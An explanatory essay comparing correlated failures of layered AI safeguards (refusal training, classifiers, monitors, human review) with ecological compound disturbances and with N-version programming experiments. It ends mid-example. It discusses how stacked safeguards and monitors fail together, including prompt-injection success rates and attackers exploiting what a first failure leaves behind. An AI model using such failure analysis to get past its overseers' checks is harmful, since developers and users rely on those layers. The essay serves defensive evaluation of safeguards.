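# Do correlated failures of AI safeguards behave like compound disturbances?

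## Layered safeguards, shared failures and compound disturbances

Layered safeguards are protective measures that AI developers use together so that one can catch what another misses. Developers may train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter what users type, and have a person later review whatever seems suspicious. Engineers call this defence in depth, and nuclear power stations have long relied on it. Its value depends on whether the safeguards fail on the same occasions.

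Forests, reefs and grasslands recover from most fires and storms, but a second shock that arrives before they have recovered from the first can do damage that nobody would have predicted from either shock alone. Ecologists call this a compound disturbance. AI safeguards that share training data, assumptions or deployment conditions can also fail together and surprise people who had relied on each one separately. There are several kinds of joint failure, though, and only some resemble compound disturbances. Distinguishing them takes a little arithmetic and a few definitions.

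### What a stack is, and why developers multiply

Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2026, has several safeguards against people who ask it to write code for breaking into a company's network. Anthropic trained the model to decline such requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the conversation as it happens and block the reply if they detect a harmful cybersecurity task. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse after the fact. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that none of these defences is perfect alone, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. A companion post adds access controls to the list.

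Each such measure is a safeguard, or layer. Several layers together form a stack, and harm gets through only if every layer fails on the same case. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compares the stack to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. It reports that attackers who get ten tries at "prompt injection" (feeding a model inputs designed to get round its safeguards) still succeed about half the time, which is a good reason to use more than one layer.

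According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". The usual way to estimate the value of a second layer is to multiply the two miss rates. If a filter misses one harmful request in ten, and a monitor behind it also misses one in ten, then one in a hundred should get past both. This assumes that the two layers fail independently, meaning that the monitor does as well on the requests that got past the filter as it does on harmful requests in general. The one in a hundred is the independence prediction, and the rate at which both layers actually fail on the same case is the joint failure rate.

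With many layers, the assumption that they fail independently matters a great deal. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, the probability that all of them fail together is one in ten billion, which is a hundred million times lower than the single technique's failure rate. If the ten always fail together, that probability is 10%, and the developer would be safer with the single technique.

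### The two-layer formula

Real stacks mostly fall somewhere between those extremes. For two layers that face the same cases there is an exact expression, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use to describe defences around a language model:

P(both fail) = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

Here p1 and p2 are the separate failure rates of the two layers, and φ (phi) is the correlation between their failure records. Each record has one entry per harmful request, which is 1 if the layer missed the request and 0 if it did not. φ is 0 if the two records are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. A developer would most like a negative φ, which means that each layer tends to catch what the other misses.

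If each layer misses 10%, the first term is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and the square root is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Each 0.1 increase in φ therefore adds 0.9 percentage points to the joint failure rate, so a φ of 0.4 raises it from 1% to 4.6%.

| φ | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.7 | 7.3% | 27% |
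| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A φ of 0.4 is plausible. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested language models as judges of whether an AI agent's proposed action was safe to carry out. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the actions. Both actually missed 5.2%, which gives a φ of about 0.43. Even so, the second judge caught roughly half of what the first let through. As Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, correlation reduces the benefit of adding a layer but does not eliminate it, as long as the new layer blocks something the old one admits.

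There is also a ceiling. Any case on which both layers fail is, trivially, a case on which the better layer fails. The joint failure rate therefore cannot exceed the failure rate of the better layer, however strong the correlation. One consequence is easy to miss. When the two rates differ, φ cannot reach 1. Yang gives its maximum, for p1 no larger than p2, as

φmax = √( p1(1−p2) / (p2(1−p1)) )

For layers that miss 5% and 20%, the maximum φ is about 0.46. At that value the joint failure rate is 5%, the same as the better layer's miss rate alone, so the weaker layer contributes nothing. The same φ between two equally good layers would be disappointing, but the second layer would still catch some of what the first missed. Anyone comparing φ across pairs of safeguards therefore has to check each layer's miss rate first.

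Correlation between failures can cancel all the benefit of stacking safeguards, but a stack can be worse than its best layer only if the layers affect one another.

Correlated failures of AI safeguards often behave like compound disturbances. The formula treats p1 and p2 as fixed, as if each layer behaved the same alongside other layers as it does alone. Deployed layers usually run in sequence, and Alotaibi and Ahmed note that a layer that alters the user's prompt changes what the next layer receives. People in the stack also change their behavior. Suppose a human reviewer working alone misses 5% of harmful requests, and the company then adds a filter in front that misses 20%. The reviewer comes to trust the filter, reads less carefully, and now misses 30% of the harmful requests that the filter lets through. The stack as a whole misses 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%, which is worse than the reviewer did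 alone and higher than the formula can give for any value of φ when the layers' miss rates are fixed at 5% and 20%.

An interaction is a joint effect that differs from what the separate effects predict. It is amplifying if the joint effect is larger than predicted and buffering if it is smaller. Correlated failure means that safeguards fail together more often than they would if they were independent. It doesn't require an interaction, because safeguards can fail together without one layer's failure affecting another. They can share a common cause, which is one fault, condition or assumption that makes several safeguards fail at once. Some cases can also be hard for every safeguard, so failures coincide even when separate teams built the safeguards, as experiments with independently written software showed decades ago.

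### The ecologists' terms

Ecologists study how disturbances interact. A disturbance is an event, such as a fire, a flood or an insect outbreak, that disrupts an ecosystem's resources or structure or destroys some of its biomass. It leaves a legacy, such as dead wood, surviving plants or gaps in the canopy. *Disturbance interactions* (Buma, 2015) sorts the effects of these legacies into two kinds. In a linked disturbance, the legacy of the first disturbance changes the likelihood, extent or severity of the second. In a compound disturbance, the combination changes how fast the ecosystem recovers or what it recovers to. A pair of events can be both, as when a windstorm alters the fire that follows it and also the forest that grows back.

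The timing of a second disturbance matters because the legacy of the first fades. Paine, Tegner and Johnson (1998) argued in *Compounded Perturbations Yield Ecological Surprises* that ecosystems usually cope with single disturbances, even large ones, and that shocks "within the normative recovery time" of the community have more serious consequences. The recovery window is the time between a failure and its full repair, when a second failure would hit a weakened system. For an AI system, the legacy might be a compromised account, and the window lasts until somebody notices and shuts the account down.

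Buma cautions in a review that interactions between disturbances do not always make things worse, and this carries over well to AI safeguards. Hurricanes cool the sea, which makes coral bleaching less likely, and a fire that kills the trees leaves bark beetles with nothing to eat. Buma found as many interactions that made ecosystems more resistant as ones that tipped them unexpectedly into a different state.

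The other caution is that two shocks in quick succession interact only if the legacy of the first weakens whatever was preventing the second. In the rainforests of the Pacific Northwest, winds that kill trees make landslides likelier on steep slopes, where living roots help hold the soil. The same winds have no such effect on shallow slopes, where friction holds the soil and roots hardly matter. By the same reasoning, a compromised account is a legacy worth worrying about only if another safeguard depends on it.

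### Three meanings of "worse than predicted"

People who say that safeguards failed "worse than predicted" may mean that joint failures are more frequent than they would be if the safeguards failed independently. They may instead mean that failures do more harm when they coincide. Or they may mean that recovery is slower or never complete. For example, engineers might repair either failure alone in a day but need a month to repair both, or the two together might leave the system permanently changed.

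How often safeguards fail together doesn't determine how much damage a joint failure does or how long it takes to repair. Yang's two judges failed together almost five times as often as independence would predict, but that figure doesn't measure whether a joint miss does more damage than an ordinary miss or takes longer to fix. Two safeguards might also fail independently, and so coincide very rarely, yet a single coincidence could be ruinous because one failure wiped the logs that engineers needed to repair the other.

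In the strict ecological sense, disturbances are compound only when recovery is slower or altered. Greater harm suggests a linked disturbance, provided that the first failure made the second more severe. Joint failures can become more frequent because the first failure makes the second likelier, because a common cause disables both layers, or because some cases are hard for both. Joint failure rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so a high φ is weak evidence that safeguard failures behave like storms and fires.

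### The interaction test and its trap

For harm, ecologists have a standard test. Let H11 be the harm when both failures happen, H10 and H01 the harm when only one or the other does, and H00 the harm when neither does. Then

I = H11 − H10 − H01 + H00

The last term is there because H10 and H01 each include the ordinary background harm, so subtracting both removes it twice. The test rearranges the additive baseline, which *Hypothesis‐Driven Research on Multiple Stressors* (Pimentel, Albini and colleagues, 2025) describes as the basis of the most common ways of classifying such interactions. If I is zero, the harms simply add up. A positive I means amplification and a negative I means buffering.

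Suppose an ordinary week costs an office $1,000 in repairs, a week with a flood costs $11,000, a week with a power cut costs $5,000, and a week with both costs $21,000. In thousands of dollars, I = 21 − 11 − 5 + 1 = 6, so the two events together cost $6,000 more than the sum of their separate effects, probably because the pumps run on electricity. If the week with both had cost only $13,000, I would be minus $2,000, perhaps because the flood had already sent everyone home and the power cut interrupted no work.

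The test causes trouble when someone applies it to a stack of safeguards. In the earlier example of a request for code to break into a network, suppose the harm is 100 if the code reaches the user. The harm is 0 if either the filter or the monitor works, and 100 if both fail. So I = 100 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 100, a large amplifying interaction.

Developers build redundant stacks of safeguards so that a single failure does almost no harm. When the layers of such a stack fail together, the harm must therefore exceed the sum of the harms from each failing alone. This would be true even if the layers failed independently or had never affected each other, so the excess is not evidence that something surprising happened to the safeguards. The course notes in UCSF's *Week 10* (2016) treat a pair of exposures as synergistic when each causes disease only if the other is present. That definition is reasonable,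 but every working stack meets it.

For a redundant stack, it is better to compare the harm from a joint failure with the harm the same request would do without safeguards. If both are 100, the two failures let the harm through and added nothing to it. If the joint failure did 150 and the unguarded request would have done 100, the extra 50 needs an explanation. Perhaps the company trusted its stack so much that it gave the model access to systems it would never have opened to an unguarded one.

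Whether ecologists find an interaction between stressors depends heavily on the baseline they use for comparison. An additive baseline can predict that a population will fall below zero. The real population stops at zero, so the gap looks like an interaction even though no mechanism causes it. The finding also depends on how synergy is defined. *Reconceptualizing synergism and antagonism among multiple stressors* compares two large reviews. One counted any effect greater than "expected" as synergy and found it in over half of its studies. The other tested its experiments against simple addition and found synergy in only a third.

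Dey and Koops (2021), in *The consequences of null model selection for predicting mortality from multiple stressors*, reanalyzed 121 experiments on survival under two stressors. They calculated the results predicted by five baselines that assume no interaction between the stressors, and 54% of the observed results fell within the range of those predictions. Many apparent interactions may therefore be due more to the choice of baseline than to the stressors.

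Engineers find it reassuring when the failure rates of safeguards multiply, because that happens when the layers fail independently. Dey and Koops likewise use "multiplicative" for a baseline without interaction, in which sensitivity to one stress is unrelated to sensitivity to the other. The word can mislead because it sounds as if one shock multiplied the damage of another.

Their baselines also show that overlap, or positive correlation, has opposite effects in the two settings. If one stress alone kills 30% of a population and another alone kills 11%, the two together kill 37.7% when sensitivities are unrelated, but only 30% when every individual vulnerable to the second is also vulnerable to the first. Overlap reduces deaths here because either stress is enough to kill. A stack of safeguards lets harm through only when all its layers fail, so overlap among their failures makes harm more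 likely.

### Four questions

Four questions separate these possibilities, whether the case is a burned forest or an AI agent that has broken into a company's servers.

1. **Did the failures coincide more often than chance?** Answering this takes the separate failure rates as well as the joint one, measured on the same cases. A single incident cannot settle it.

2. **What did they share?** The answer may be a common cause, such as the same training data or the same mistaken assumption, or it may only be that the cases were hard.

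3. **Which prediction did the outcome exceed?** It could be a prediction about how often the safeguards fail together, how much harm follows or how long repair takes. For harm in a redundant stack, the sum of the single failures is the wrong prediction to use.

4. **Did one failure make the next likelier, worse or slower to repair?** This calls for a legacy that somebody can point to, and for a second failure that arrived while the legacy was still there. A change in the likelihood or severity of the second failure makes a linked disturbance. Only a change in the speed or end point of recovery makes a compound one.

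## Windstorm followed by fire: what ecologists found

Ecosystems usually recover from a single shock, but a second one that arrives too soon can change them permanently. Paine and colleagues explained this by evolution. Every species descends from ancestors that lived through fires, storms and floods, and its traits roughly match how often those events occur. A forest that burns every century or two is full of trees that can reseed burned ground. How long a community stays vulnerable after a shock depends on how far its species can spread and how old they must be to reproduce, so it may be a few seasons for algae on a rock and many decades for a spruce forest.

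Two disturbances can destroy an ecosystem without any coordination if the first happens to remove whatever the community would have used to recover from the second. Buma quotes an ecologist who did not expect this danger and wrote in 1975 that several disturbances were unlikely to be "so perverse as to combine intelligently" and destroy an ecosystem.

Paine and colleagues described six cases in which something like this seems to have happened. In San Francisco Bay, the shocks were a flood, a drought and an invading clam. Through earlier floods and droughts, the animals in the mud of the northern bay had changed with the weather, with freshwater species spreading in wet years and saltwater species returning in dry ones. A flood in 1986 killed many of them, and the clam, which came from Asia, then spread across the mud. Dry years followed, but the usual dry-year animals did not come back, apparently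 because the clam had taken their place. There is no similar bay for comparison, so nobody knows how the clam would have fared without the flood.

In *A Review and Case Study of Multiple Interacting Disturbances in Forest Ecosystems*, Kleinman (2021) uses another of the six cases, from Hawaii, to distinguish linked effects from compound ones. The linked effect was that volcanic ash thinned the native plants in a national park, making it easier for a fast-growing foreign plant to invade. The foreign plant also had a compound effect, because it added large amounts of nitrogen to the soil and so changed which plants would follow.

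### A storm and a fire in Colorado

In October 1997 a windstorm flattened about 10,340 hectares of Routt National Forest in northern Colorado. Five years later, fires burned about 14,000 hectares in the same area, including roughly 40% of the fallen forest. Because the wind damage and the fires only partly overlapped, ecologists could compare stands affected by wind, fire or both.

The 40% figure alone can't establish that fallen wood made a patch more likely to burn. Standing forest burned too, and flames spread from each patch to its neighbours, so thousands of burned hectares count as very few independent events. The pattern of damage within the burned area is better evidence. Buma reports that the fallen timber had rearranged the fuel and so changed where the fire burned most severely, which is the linked part of the interaction.

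The windstorm and fire had a compound effect on the supply of seed. Many lodgepole pines keep their seed in cones that stay shut until a fire heats them. Normally a severe fire kills the parent trees, opens the cones and drops the seed on bare, sunny ground, and young pines come up thickly. In the blown-down stands, the fire burned hotter and longer in a compacted bed of fallen wood and consumed the cones and their seed. Trees can also reseed a burn from its unburned edges, but the patches of severe fire were now so large that seed could not reach all of the ground inside them.

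These two mechanisms are separate, and the second depends on the linked effect. Larger severe patches are a change in the fire itself, and they slowed recovery only because some of the trees relied on seed from outside. Quaking aspen can resprout from its roots, so it needed neither the cones nor seed from the edges. *Is initial post-disturbance regeneration indicative of longer-term trajectories?* (Gill, Jarvis and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier work in which aspen came back as densely after wind and fire as after fire alone, while the combination largely suppressed the conifers. Parts of the forest may therefore turn from conifers to aspen.

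Between 1999 and 2001, loggers removed fallen timber from some of the blown-down stands. Kleinman reports that when the fire reached those stands, it burned less intensely and destroyed fewer cones, and more young lodgepole pines came up afterwards. Removing the storm's legacy of fallen timber weakened the effect, which is the most persuasive evidence from Routt that the legacy was the cause. It falls short of a proper experiment because loggers don't choose their sites at random.

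The logging buffered the damage to the pines but amplified the loss of stored carbon. Fires turn some wood into charcoal, which resists decay and stores carbon for a long time. Researchers expected the logged stands to have the greatest net loss of this carbon because loggers had removed so much wood.

### Thirteen years of regrowth

An altered recovery takes a long time to observe. Gill and colleagues counted young trees in 180 permanent plots at Routt between 2003 and 2015 to see whether early counts predicted later ones. They concluded that early regrowth predicted later regrowth well after wind alone, but poorly after fire or after wind and fire together.

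Their regressions are less clear-cut than that. The table gives each stand type's adjusted R², which is roughly the share of the variation in later tree density that early density accounts for. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no predictive value. "Younger" stands grew up after fires around 1880, and "old" stands are more than 200 years old.

| Stand before the storm | Wind only | Fire only | Wind and fire |
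|---|---|---|---|
| Younger spruce and fir | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Old spruce and fir | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Younger lodgepole pine | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Old lodgepole pine | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

In three of the four types, stands hit by both wind and fire were more predictable than stands that had only burned. Fire seems to account for most of the unpredictability, and these results show no sign that an earlier windstorm added to it. Gill and colleagues offer a sensible explanation. A storm topples the tall trees but leaves many saplings alive, and these grow into the next forest. A severe fire kills the saplings too, so regrowth starts from scratch and depends on the weather in the following years.

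Kleinman's catalogue of studies nevertheless lists this one as an amplifying interaction, and its text compares stands hit by both wind and fire with stands hit only by wind. The stands hit by both do look unstable by that comparison. But testing whether two shocks together had a new effect requires comparing the pair with each shock alone, especially the worse one.

These figures cover the number of young trees, not their species, which changed a great deal in some places. In old spruce and fir stands hit by both the windstorm and the fire, only lodgepole pine came up at first. By 2010 it had disappeared, and aspen and fir had taken over. By 2014 the aspen had gone too, fir was dominant, and some lodgepole had returned. A forecast based only on how those plots looked in 2004 would have predicted the wrong mix of species.

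Predictability also depended on how much grew back at the start. Plots with more than 1,000 young trees per hectare of some species developed predictably regardless of the disturbance. In plots with sparse early regrowth, the early counts didn't predict how the forest developed. Wind followed by fire tends to leave conifers sparse, so the combination may make a forest harder to predict, even though the averages don't show it.

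### Pulling trees down on purpose

Researchers couldn't choose which stands the Colorado storm struck, but in a Georgia experiment they could choose which plots received simulated wind damage. In *Interactions between wind and fire disturbance in forests*, Cannon, Henderson and colleagues (2019) marked out twelve plots in a pine forest more than 80 years old. In six of them, they used a cable and winch to pull down about 80% of the stand, measured by the cross-sectional area of its trunks, starting with the largest trees. They pulled the trees northward, as a typical tornado would. A year later, refuge staff burned half of the winched plots and half of the others. This left three plots for each of the four combinations, including three that were neither winched nor burned.

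The researchers then looked for interactions in 26 measures of the young plants, such as their density, their size and the number of species. With that many tests, about one should look significant at the usual 5% level by luck alone. They therefore applied a correction that holds the smallest p-value to 0.05 divided by 26, or about 0.0019, the next smallest to 0.05 divided by 25, and so on until one fails. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there is really no interaction.)

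Only two of the 26 measures passed, both amplifying and both for winged sumac, a fast-growing shrub. Without the correction, five more would have passed, all of them buffering. The correction is probably too strict here, because many of the measures overlap. So the experiment is good evidence that the sumac responded to the combination, but rather weak evidence that nothing else did.

The sumac's figures can go straight into the interaction test. Its biomass grew by 0.01 kilograms per square metre in the untouched plots, by 0.01 after fire alone, by 0.01 after winching alone and by 0.09 after both:

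I = 0.09 − 0.01 − 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.08

The plots that received both treatments gained 0.09, nine times the 0.01 expected if the two effects had simply added up. The published figures are rounded to two decimals, so the exact multiple is imprecise, but rounding can't account for a gap of that size. Sumac sprouts and germinates readily after fire, and the winching had let in light.

Whether a positive I is bad news depends on what the researchers measured. The density of young trees and shrubs of all species rose by 0.67 stems per square metre in the untouched plots, by 0.51 after winching and by 0.72 after both treatments, but fell by 0.04 after fire alone. This gives an I of 0.72 + 0.04 − 0.51 + 0.67, or 0.92. Cannon and colleagues class this as a possible buffering effect, because fire alone held back the young plants and the earlier winching offset that. The effect was no longer statistically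 significant after the correction. More than half of the increase in the plots that received both treatments was sumac, so much of the understorey's apparent resilience came from the amplified growth of one shrub.

A separate test measured how saplings recovered after the fire killed their stems. About 84% resprouted from the base, whether or not the researchers had winched down the trees around them. But in the winched plots, the new sprouts weighed 2 to 2.5 times as much as sprouts from saplings of the same size in plots that had only burned. This suggests that an earlier windstorm can help saplings recover from a fire.

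This is a buffering effect on the speed of recovery, and so a compound effect in Buma's sense, though in the opposite direction from the one at Routt. But the test compared only two of the four treatments, both with fire, so it cannot rule out that more light makes every sapling grow faster, burned or not. In that case, the fire and the winching had separate, opposing effects. Cannon and colleagues acknowledge that extra light and less competition could explain the result.

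They had also expected seedlings to survive the fire on the mounds of earth left by uprooted trees, because heat decreases with height above the flames. But 12% of the lower seedlings on burned mounds survived, and none of the higher ones did. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the results didn't support the prediction. It is easy to think of plausible explanations for how one shock affects another, but some of them are wrong.

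### Kilograms or ratios

The same Georgia plots show how the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The table gives the biomass of young sweetgum trees, in kilograms per square metre, from 2011 to 2014.

| | Without fire | With fire | Fire's effect on the change | Fire's effect on the growth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees left standing | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.06 | −0.12 | × 0.43 |
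| Trees pulled down | 0.09 to 0.33 | 0.04 to 0.06 | −0.22 | × 0.41 |

If the two disturbances had additive effects, the sweetgum would lose the same number of kilograms to fire whether or not the big trees were standing. It lost 0.12 kg under standing trees and 0.22 kg where the researchers had winched them down. Winching nearly doubled the loss, so the interaction looks strongly amplifying.

On a multiplicative baseline, fire should cut growth by the same proportion in the winched plots as under standing trees. Under standing trees, sweetgum doubled in weight without fire but shrank to 0.86 of its starting weight with fire, which is 0.43 of what it would otherwise have reached. The corresponding figure in the winched plots is 0.41, which is nearly identical, so there is no interaction on this baseline. Cannon and colleagues took logarithms of biomass before testing it, which moves the comparison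 towards ratios, and they found no sign of an interaction for sweetgum.

Both verdicts are arithmetically correct. Sweetgum grew much faster in the gaps, so a fire that halves growth everywhere would destroy more kilograms there, even though its proportional effect is the same. The ratio is the better measure of whether the winching changed how fire affects a sapling, while the difference in kilograms is more useful for working out how much wood the forest lost.

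The sumac result holds on either baseline, which makes it much more convincing than an interaction that holds on only one. In plots that received both treatments, the number of sumac stems rose nearly ninefold, from 0.05 to 0.44 per square metre. Based on the other three treatments, the multiplicative baseline predicts a slight fall and the additive baseline predicts a rise of 0.04.

### Beetles and fire

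In studies published in 2014, Harvey and colleagues found little sign that bark beetle outbreaks had altered how lodgepole forests recovered from fire, even though the beetles kill whole hillsides of trees and leave them standing dry. The fires they studied, in Wyoming, Idaho and Montana, had burned no more than a few years after the outbreaks. Kleinman explains that the closed cones had stayed on the dead trees, so their seed could still sprout after the fire.

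The comparison with Routt involves the same pine, which stores its seed in the same way. Wind and beetles both killed a great many trees shortly before a fire. But the wind had thrown the cones into the fuel, while the beetles left them hanging above it, so only the wind damaged the seed supply the pines needed to recover.

Douglas fir has no such store of seed. In a 2013 study, Harvey and colleagues found that beetle-killed Douglas firs had failed to supply seed after a fire, so the two disturbances together did reduce regrowth. This happened only where the fire had been light, because severe fire left few seedlings with or without beetles.

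Buma points out that the severity of a fire in lodgepole forests depends mainly on the weather while it burns, which beetles don't change. But long-dead trees may burn more severely on very dry and windy days. For decades, researchers have studied how beetles affect fire severity without settling the question, and a review of work from 2000 to 2021 is titled *On the limited consensus of mountain pine beetle impacts on wildfire*.

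Beetle outbreaks do sometimes affect recovery after fire. Carlson, Sibold and colleagues (2017), in *Evidence of compounded disturbance effects on vegetation recovery following high-severity wildfire*, studied a Colorado fire that had burned through forest with severe spruce beetle damage. They found that vegetation grew back more slowly where the earlier outbreak had been worse. They used satellite images to track vegetation in general, whereas most of the other studies counted young trees, which may partly explain the different result.

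### What the reviews found

Kleinman, Goode and colleagues (2019), in *Ecological consequences of compound disturbances in forest ecosystems*, collected 59 studies that measured how forests recovered from more than one disturbance. The catalogue in the version reprinted in Kleinman's dissertation has 81 entries, because some studies covered several combinations of disturbances. Of these entries, 63 are amplifying, 13 neutral, 2 buffering and 3 mixed.

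This seems to contradict Buma's judgement that interactions increase resistance as often as they cause unexpected regime shifts. But Buma also counted linked effects, such as fires that leave beetles with nothing to eat, and the 2019 review left those out. The review also warns that its search was more likely to find studies that reported an interaction. Researchers who find no interaction have less reason to put "compound disturbance" in their abstracts. The tally is therefore a poor estimate of how often two shocks amplify each other in nature.

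The entries are not independent either. Nine of the eleven on wind and fire are amplifying, but this is not decisive because the eleven cover only five pairs of events, one of which is the Georgia experiment. Five of the entries come from Routt and three more from a single storm and fire in Minnesota. For beetles followed by fire, seven of the nine entries are neutral.

Whether a combination of disturbances appears to have a buffering or amplifying effect often depends on what the researchers measured. Every combination that had a buffering effect on one measure had an amplifying effect on another, as with the logging at Routt. Timing is an imperfect guide to whether disturbances interact. Most of the interactions involved disturbances no more than five years apart, but the Minnesota storm and fire interacted after eight years, and beetle outbreaks and fires within three years of each other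 often did not interact.

Dudney, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Change Effects on Interacting Disturbances in Forest Ecosystems*, found that ecologists disagree about what "compound" means. Some use it for any combination of disturbances that threatens a forest's ability to recover, others for effects that add up, and others for effects larger than the sum. Dudney and colleagues use it whenever several disturbances together do more damage than any one of them would alone. If fire alone would kill 30 trees in a stand, beetles alone would kill 20, and the two together would kill 45, that is a compound disturbance by their definition, even though the total is five less than the sum.

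This loose definition is useful because disturbances that don't interact can still do severe damage to forests. In the Appalachians, wind, drought and an invasive insect together killed trees on an unprecedented scale, and Dudney and colleagues report that the three had separate effects. But almost any pair of AI failures would meet this definition, so it can't help determine whether safeguards fail in a special way. Buma's narrower definition helps answer that question because it requires a change in recovery.

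Interactions are also hard to detect. According to Dudney and colleagues, estimating one as precisely as the effect of a single disturbance can take 16 times as much data. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so in a balanced experiment its margin of error is twice as large, and halving that margin takes four times the data. If the interaction is also only half the size of the main effect, the study needs four times as much again. With three plots per treatment, or one storm and one fire, researchers will mostly detect only strong interactions. A small study's finding of "no interaction" therefore deserves little confidence, as does its estimate of the exact size of a large one.

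### What a case about AI safeguards has to show

The trees that fell at Routt in October 1997 fell together because the same wind hit them. Ecologists count that storm as one disturbance, even though the trees' failures were highly correlated. Two AI filters that miss the same request because they learned from the same data are like two trees hit by the same wind. Their correlated failure alone is not comparable to a storm followed by a fire, which involves a second disturbance.

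To show that one AI safeguard failure compounded another, somebody has to identify what the first left behind that made the second worse, as fallen wood from a windstorm can worsen a later fire. An example is a password that leaked in the first failure and that nobody had changed before the second. Two disturbances can happen close together without compounding. Beetles caused vast damage just before the fires, but recovery in many lodgepole forests was no worse for it, because the seed was still in the trees.

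The case must also compare the combined effect of the two failures with the effect of each alone, using a defensible measure and baseline. For a compound disturbance, that measure must be recovery. If the worse failure alone would have taken just as long to repair, the other added nothing, much as the windstorm at Routt seems to have added little to the unpredictability that the fire caused.

The best evidence would come from the equivalent of the logging. Engineers could replay an incident with the leaked password revoked and see whether the second failure still happens, or whether repair gets quicker. Developers have an advantage over foresters because they can often run the same test many times, while nobody can repeat the storm of 1997. Their disadvantage is that an attacker, unlike wind or fire, can look for whatever the first failure left behind and use it.

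## Independently written programs that failed on the same inputs

Two computer programs written by people who have never met seem to have no reason to fail together, unlike two trees hit by the same wind. In the 1970s, software engineers built a method called N-version programming on that intuition. Several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions side by side and takes the majority answer. The method relies on the versions failing independently. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed.

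### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), directly tested whether independently written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence problem. The program reads simulated radar echoes, checks fifteen conditions (for example, whether some of the points fit inside a circle of a given size) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Each program got a different set of tests, because a common set would have filtered out common faults.

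The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program. They counted a test as a failure if any of a program's 241 outputs was wrong. Even by that strict standard, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests, and the average program failed about 700 times.

The test of independence starts from each program's own failure rate. Multiplying the 27 success rates gives P0, the chance that no program fails on a given input. A similar sum gives P1, the chance that exactly one fails. Whatever remains is the chance that at least two fail together:

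P(two or more) = 1 − P0 − P1

For these programs that comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, roughly ten times as many, and two of those inputs made eight programs fail. Knight and Leveson calculated a z-statistic, the distance from the prediction in standard deviations, of 100.51. Any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

When failures are rare, multiplying two programs' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often they fail together. Program 3, from Virginia, failed 2,297 times and program 20, from Irvine, failed 936 times. Independence predicts about two joint failures, but the observed number was 325, about 150 times as many. Yet φ for this pair is only about 0.22. Independence predicts so few joint failures for two reliable programs that even a mild correlation can raise the number many times over. Evaluations of very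 reliable safeguards should therefore consider the ratio of observed to predicted joint failures as well as φ.

In a preliminary analysis, every common fault turned up at both universities, which suggests that the faults didn't come from habits students had picked up at one university. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different ways, depending on which point is in the middle. Knight and Leveson later found that seemingly unrelated mistakes, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs, could also cause failures on the same inputs.

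### The objection from UCLA

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped to invent N-version programming, blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers". He and several former students also thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. This objection is serious because, if careless work caused the shared faults, a more rigorous process might make the programs fail independently.

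In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, written about 1990, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The UCLA group had reported that identical faults were rare in its own programs but had not tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson also argued that the UCLA specification fixed so much of each algorithm that the programs had little room to differ.

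The most convincing answer is a replication by a NASA-led group, reported in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. The group collected twenty programs from four universities, using a development method close to the one at UCLA, and again found that failures were not independent. All these experiments used students and small problems, so they don't settle what would happen with professionals working on large systems. The most experienced real-time programmer in the 1986 group did make several of the same mistakes as the others, but this is evidence from only one person.

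Avizienis was right that voting helps. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three of the 27 programs, picked at random, would fail about 37 times in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program, a reduction of some 95%. But an engineer who assumed the programs failed independently and multiplied their failure rates would have predicted about one failure in a million, which is too low by a factor of more than thirty.

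### Why working separately isn't enough

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained how programs could fail together even when their programmers had no contact. Its model uses only one quantity, θ(x), which is the chance that a separately written program fails on input x. This measures how difficult the input is. If a thousand programmers each wrote the program and 500 of the results failed on x, θ(x) would be 0.5.

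On any single input x, two separately written programs fail independently. Once the difficulty θ(x) is known, learning that one program failed doesn't change the chance that the other did. The chance that both fail on x is therefore θ(x) × θ(x).

In use, though, the input varies. Averaging over all inputs, a single program fails with probability E[θ], where E means the average, and two programs fail together with probability E[θ²]. The independence prediction is (E[θ])², which squares the average instead of averaging the squares. The difference between those two quantities is the variance:

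E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance in difficulty is positive, so separately written programs will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 90% of inputs are easy, with θ = 0.01, and the other 10% are hard, with θ = 0.5.
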